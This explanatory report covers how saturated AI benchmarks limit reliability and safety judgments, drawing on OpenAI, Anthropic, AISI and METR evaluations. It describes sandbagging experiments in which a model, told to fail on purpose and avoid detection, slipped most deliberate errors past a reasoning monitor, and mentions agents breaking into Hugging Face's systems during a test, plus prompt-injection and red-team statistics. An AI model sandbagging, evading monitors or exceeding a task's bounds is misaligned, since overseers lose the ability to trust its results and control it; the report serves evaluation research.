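*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs, with 58.3%, but second when all 20 had to succeed, with 46.9%. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its score for all 20 runs was 17.6%. The scores for all 20 runs may be somewhat too high because they come from a plug-in estimate, which treats the observed success rate as the true one. If a model solves a task in 9 of 10 runs, the plug-in estimate of its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The formula in *τ-bench* avoids this bias by calculating the share of all possible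 sets of eight of those runs that contain no failure, which is 9 of 45, or 20%.

An all-runs score therefore measures a mixture of consistency and the original ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately. For a task that a model solves with frequency p, their measure is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also includes how well models handle rewording and technical faults and how well they predict their own success, improved only slightly over those two years.

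These measures can saturate too. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models scored near the ceiling on resistance to technical faults, though they still differed in sensitivity to rewording. A model that solves an item 99.9% of the time would solve it in all eight runs 99.2% of the time. Requiring 100 successes would lower the score to 90%, but the tester would have to pay for at least 100 runs of each item.

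### Chaining steps into longer tasks

A tester can also combine easy steps into one long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, the number of steps it can finish with probability s is

number of steps = ln(s)/ln(p)

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. A difference of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy per step therefore produces a tenfold difference in task length.

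*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each common word in it. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models didn't need to plan or know anything else. The researchers graded each addition relative to the model's previous total, so an early mistake did not automatically make later steps wrong.

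All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would give a chance of about 50%, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have fallen from its almost perfect start.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as that share rose, so seeing past mistakes made new ones more likely. Very large models stayed almost perfect after 100 turns if the earlier answers were all correct, but they too became less accurate when those answers contained errors. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not become less accurate, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. They may have learned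 during training to aim for the right answer, or may have largely ignored their earlier answers.

A model can also do better than the formula predicts if it notices and corrects its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the 69 steps only as a baseline, though it cites evidence that agents often fail to recover from a first mistake.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions models could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's to 99.95%. A tester would need about 14,000 separate steps per model to detect that difference. A chain also needs many steps, but a program can generate them with almost no effort.

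### Chains of old benchmark problems

The same approach can reuse items from existing benchmarks. *R-Horizon* (2025) links problems so that the answer to one determines a number in the next, and gives credit only if the model solves all of them. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had similar scores on two years of the AIME mathematics contest, but very different scores on chains of five problems.

| Contest | Single problems | Five chained problems | Expected with independent errors |
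|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 69.2% | 72% |
| AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 29.2% | 67% |

The 2024 result is close to what independent errors would produce, but the 2025 result is far below that. The researchers found that models often stopped after answering only some of the problems and spent too much of their reasoning on the early ones. A long chain therefore also tests how a model divides its effort, which the single problems did not. *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) combines two to thirteen problems from different subjects, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 43.3%. But many of those tasks also contain encoded instructions or irrelevant text, so chaining alone doesn't explain the low score.

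*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposed in 2025 that errors accumulate at a constant rate during a task. Its author, Toby Ord, concluded in 2026 that the rate probably falls as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao shows that success rates on ordinary tasks of different lengths can't settle this question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make the rate appear to fall. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of half the tasks and a 10% chance in each hour of the rest. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, although it is constant within every task.

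Repeated runs can help because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In METR's original data, Zhao finds evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for five frontier models. The result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the newer data it depends on how METR obtained the human times. Experiments that vary the length of the same task, like that of Sinha and colleagues, are more direct.

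### Cost, time and quality

Models that solve the same items can still differ in how many resources, such as actions, they use on each one. Measures of resource use have no 100% ceiling, and they can be precise even with few items. If one model uses 20% fewer actions than another on average, and the difference varies between items with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, about 24 items are enough for the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors. However, some of these measures can change even when the model's ability does not.

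| Measure | What else can change it | Relation to the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per solved item | The developer's prices | A different property: value for money |
| Time per solved item | Hardware and the number of other users | A different property: speed |
| Actions per solved item | A harness that combines several actions into one | The same ability only if the test was meant to measure efficient planning |
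| Quality of the result | The preferences of whoever grades it | The same skill at a higher level, if a better result requires more of it |

A single run is also a poor guide to how much computing an agent will use on a task. Rabanser and colleagues found that this amount varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, a test of general assistants. For most models, it varied more on harder tasks.

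A tester can make old items harder by limiting how much each model may spend on each one. If two models both score 99% with a budget of $10 per item, a limit of $1 may lower their scores to 90% and 60%. The gap shows which model does better on a small budget, but not which would solve harder problems with a larger one. A model that reasons slowly but can solve very difficult problems might score lowest under the $1 limit.

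Measures of quality stay closer to the original skill. If every model can write a program that sorts a list correctly, a tester can compare how fast the programs run. The number of additions a model can do without a mistake is also open-ended. But equal improvements on such a scale may not be equally hard. Cutting a program's running time from ten seconds to five may take one obvious change, while cutting it from five seconds to four may require a new algorithm.

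## What a score at the ceiling can support in a safety decision

Developers also test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results help them decide which safeguards a model needs before release. That decision depends more on whether any of the models could cause serious harm than on which one is best.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

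Most tests of dangerous abilities are easier than the real task. A test might use a small, undefended network, while a real attacker may face a large, defended one. A model that fails the easier test very probably can't do the real task, so a low score helps rule out the danger. A perfect score removes that argument, but it doesn't show that the model could do the real task.

Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 99% of the time. How much the result should change the 10% estimate depends on how often harmless models pass. The table gives the chance that the model is dangerous after each result.

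| Result | Harmless models pass 20% of the time | Harmless models pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails | 0.14% | 2.2% |
| The model passes | 35% | 10.4% |

As models in general improve, the test moves from the left column to the right. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, so it barely changes the tester's estimate of danger in either direction.

The asymmetry reverses when the test is the real task, because one genuine success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure may be due to bad luck or a poor harness.

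A low score rules out a danger only if the model could not have done better. Models often refuse questions about dangerous subjects, which lowers their scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, for which OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score of 80% as a warning level. Astra scored 63%, but its score was 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct to be cautious.

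A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The monitor caught nearly all of those by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags by choice. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing so, which weakens any argument that rests on a low score.

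### OpenAI's judgments about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, each requiring stronger safeguards. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

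On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had not established that the model was Critical, but it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September and designated the model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI did not rely on that score, because Astra may have seen the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

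The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts had Astra work on a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours and worked on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Astra then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

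Irregular, an outside company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The threshold also refers to "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI has published details of only two. The designation is therefore still partly a judgment, though successes on real targets support it far better than the perfect benchmark score does.

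Cybersecurity is not the only area where OpenAI has found its tests saturated.

| Area | Older tests | OpenAI's view of them | Evidence used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | An internal set of hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench | Saturated, retired | Six newer benchmarks, expert-led tests on real software, and Irregular's tests |
| Biology, High threshold | The laboratory-knowledge questions and TroubleshootingBench | Possibly saturated or close to it; may be retired | No replacement yet |
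| AI research | Monorepo-Bench, a coding test | Becoming saturated | Realistic research tasks, such as fixing 41 real bugs |
| Resistance to malicious instructions | Two older sets of attacks | Saturated, retired | Attacks generated by another AI system |

TroubleshootingBench tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI thinks it may be nearly saturated even though Astra scored only 48%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct. Both scores are above the warning level of 36.4%, which is the score of a good expert. A test used to rule out a danger stops being useful once models pass its warning level, even if they are far from 100%.

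Harder tests can restore the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI kept one test and added three that ask models to predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. Astra did not reach the warning level on any of the four. OpenAI explains that one of these tasks is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited ability at the real task. Astra scored 0.40 on that test, below the warning level of 0.60. The weak point is the warning level, which OpenAI set partly by surveying 14 outside experts and calls preliminary. If it is too high, a dangerous model could score below it.

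### Anthropic's judgments about its 2026 models

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic could simply rule this out for a model whose benchmark scores fell below certain limits, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledges that the model had roughly reached them. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical post on LessWrong, gives the example of a task where the limit was a 100-fold speed-up of a program and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental harness. According to Anthropic, that was more than twice what the model achieved with the standard harness, so a rule-out based on the standard harness alone would have understated the model's ability.

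Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It relied mainly on staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's use of the same survey in a separate risk report. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw none. Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four switched to the lowest option and one never directly answered the question. METR also thought it plausible that the survey's title and wording made employees somewhat more likely to give answers that would rule the threshold out.

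METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. A developer has no record of public use when it decides whether to release a new model. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers completely, in which case even a perfect survey would have been too narrow. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but METR reports that Anthropic removed nothing.

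For later models, Anthropic has relied partly on comparisons with other models. It judged that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the research threshold, partly because its research abilities are similar to those of Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model that had not crossed it either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 notes that the model is less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models. This reasoning is sound if the comparison is accurate, and transcripts of tasks that both models solve might help to check that. But any mistake in judging the earlier model carries over to the later one. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts the comparison but complains that the tests of autonomy are fully saturated and that Anthropic shows no sign of replacing them.

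Anthropic has also changed how it uses thresholds. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy adopted in February 2026 that puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This approach suits cases where tests no longer give clear results, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

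*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes Anthropic as writing of Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". The model solved nearly all of the Cybench benchmark but only 66% of CyberGym, so not every benchmark was at its ceiling.

### A network attack in 32 steps

The Last Ones, a test from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a simulated attack on a company network, divided into 32 steps. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The score is the number of steps a model completes, which gives more information than a pass or a fail.

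In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 out of 32 steps and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. If AISI had recorded only whether models finished, every earlier model would have scored zero, and the results wouldn't have shown their progress toward the end. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average.

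AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a later test in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance (p = 0.37 by an exact test). However, the newer version is probably more capable, because it also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI points out that a developer can greatly improve a model without releasing it under a new name. A safety decision based on a test of an early version may therefore be out of date by the time of release.

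While no model could finish The Last Ones, the test supported the argument that models could not yet carry out a whole attack on a company by themselves. That argument applied only up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and scores were still rising at that limit. Mythos Preview then finished the test, so the argument no longer holds. AISI concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. It can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended one, because the simulated network has no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

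AISI expects that the best models will soon do too well on undefended networks for those tests to distinguish between them, and it plans tests with monitoring and a live response to attacks. Its shorter cyber tasks are already too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the models can manage. The limit keeps the models comparable, but scores under it understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do, so a low score is weak evidence of safety.

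### The evidential ceiling

When testers check a model's safeguards instead of its abilities, a perfect score is the reassuring result, because it means that the model never produced a harmful answer. How reassuring it should be depends on how many times they tried. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between acceptable and elevated risk, given what the tester can afford. A test has one ceiling for evidence of safety and another for evidence of danger. For n independent trials, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a result with no failures:

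factor in favour of acceptable risk = ((1 − acceptable failure rate)/(1 − elevated failure rate))ⁿ

Suppose a failure rate of 0.1% would be acceptable and one of 1% would not. A model with the lower rate has a 90.5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure (0.999¹⁰⁰), and a model with the higher rate has a 36.6% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). A perfect result is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely at the acceptable rate. A tester who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should put the chance of the acceptable one at 71% after a perfect result. Scoring the same 100 answers in a new way cannot raise that ratio of 2.5.

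| Acceptable and elevated failure rates | Factor from 100 trials without a failure | Trials needed for a factor of 10 | Trials needed for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | about 14,000 | 25 | 49 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 2.5 | 255 | 509 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 1.09 | about 2,600 | about 5,100 |
| 0.001% and 0.01% | 1.01 | about 26,000 | about 51,000 |

Kaur concludes from eight existing safety test sets, the largest with 2,100 items, that a test can give nearly conclusive evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. The sets are large enough to test for harms that occur about once in a hundred tries but far too small for rarer harms, which may include catastrophic ones. The harm rates are assumptions, since few developers publish them, but the conclusion would hold over a wide range of rates.

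What a single failure implies about a model's failure rate depends on the number of trials. Suppose the acceptable rate is 0.1% and the elevated rate is 1%. Exactly one failure in 100 trials is about 4 times as likely at the elevated rate. With 500 trials, that result is about 9 times as likely at the acceptable rate, because a model with the elevated rate would be expected to fail about five times.

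Improving the attacks can raise the ceiling with less effort than running more trials. Suppose a team of experts would break the safeguards of 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model's risk is acceptable rise by a factor of 9. If the team would break 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. These figures are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To use this method, a developer has to try the attack on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report how often such attacks succeed. If a team adapts each attempt to the last one, all its attempts together count as one trial, however many prompts it sends.

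The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble what the model will encounter in use. Many test sets contain variations on a few templates. With 25 similar prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. If real attackers use a method that the test leaves out, a perfect result gives no upper bound on how often they will succeed.

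Near the top of the scale, small differences in safeguard scores can matter a lot. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in web pages and other material, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This 3.6-point gain cuts the rate of successful attacks by a factor of 18. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 500 times would still have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

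### Harder tests or earlier safeguards

A developer whose tests are saturated can build harder ones before deciding whether to add safeguards, or add the safeguards right away. The better choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards is 100 times as bad as burdening a harmless one with them, the developer should add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%.

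Suppose also that a saturated test has left that chance at 10%. Lowering it to 1% would take evidence that favours safety by a factor of at least 11. If the question is whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 1%, a perfect result on 100 trials would lower the chance only to about 4%. The developer should therefore add the safeguards without waiting for that test, since no result from it would change the decision. A perfect result on about 270 trials could change it. A developer can find out whether a test is worth waiting for by calculating its evidential ceiling in advance.

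The decision to act depends on the estimated 10% chance of danger, which the saturated test can't provide. If other evidence put that chance at 0.1%, the same perfect score would be no reason to act. Opus 4.6 reached most of Anthropic's benchmark limits, and months of public use then gave no sign that it could automate research. If Anthropic had treated saturation as proof of danger, it would probably have been wrong. By contrast, OpenAI imposed controls in Astra's case when it could no longer rule out a Critical capability, and 25 days later it concluded that the model had one.

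Unnecessary safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and it expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. A harder test could prevent such delays and interruptions for harmless models, as OpenAI's new biology tests spared Astra the strictest safeguards in that field.

Harder tests take time to build, and models may soon reach their ceiling too. For Astra's release, OpenAI added SRE-Bench, which tests the ability to analyse software without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks when given four attempts at each. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test.

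A test can also be too hard to rule anything out. If a model fails against a network with expert defenders, it may still be able to attack the many organisations that have none. AISI is building defended networks to track the progress of the best models. It already advises organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems, because the test without defenders has shown that weak networks are at risk.

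The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a safeguard is burdensome and a suitable test is nearly ready. It is weak when a precaution is easy to take and can later be reversed. For example, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to the standard it would require for models above its AI research threshold, so that it would not first have to determine whether a model had crossed that threshold.
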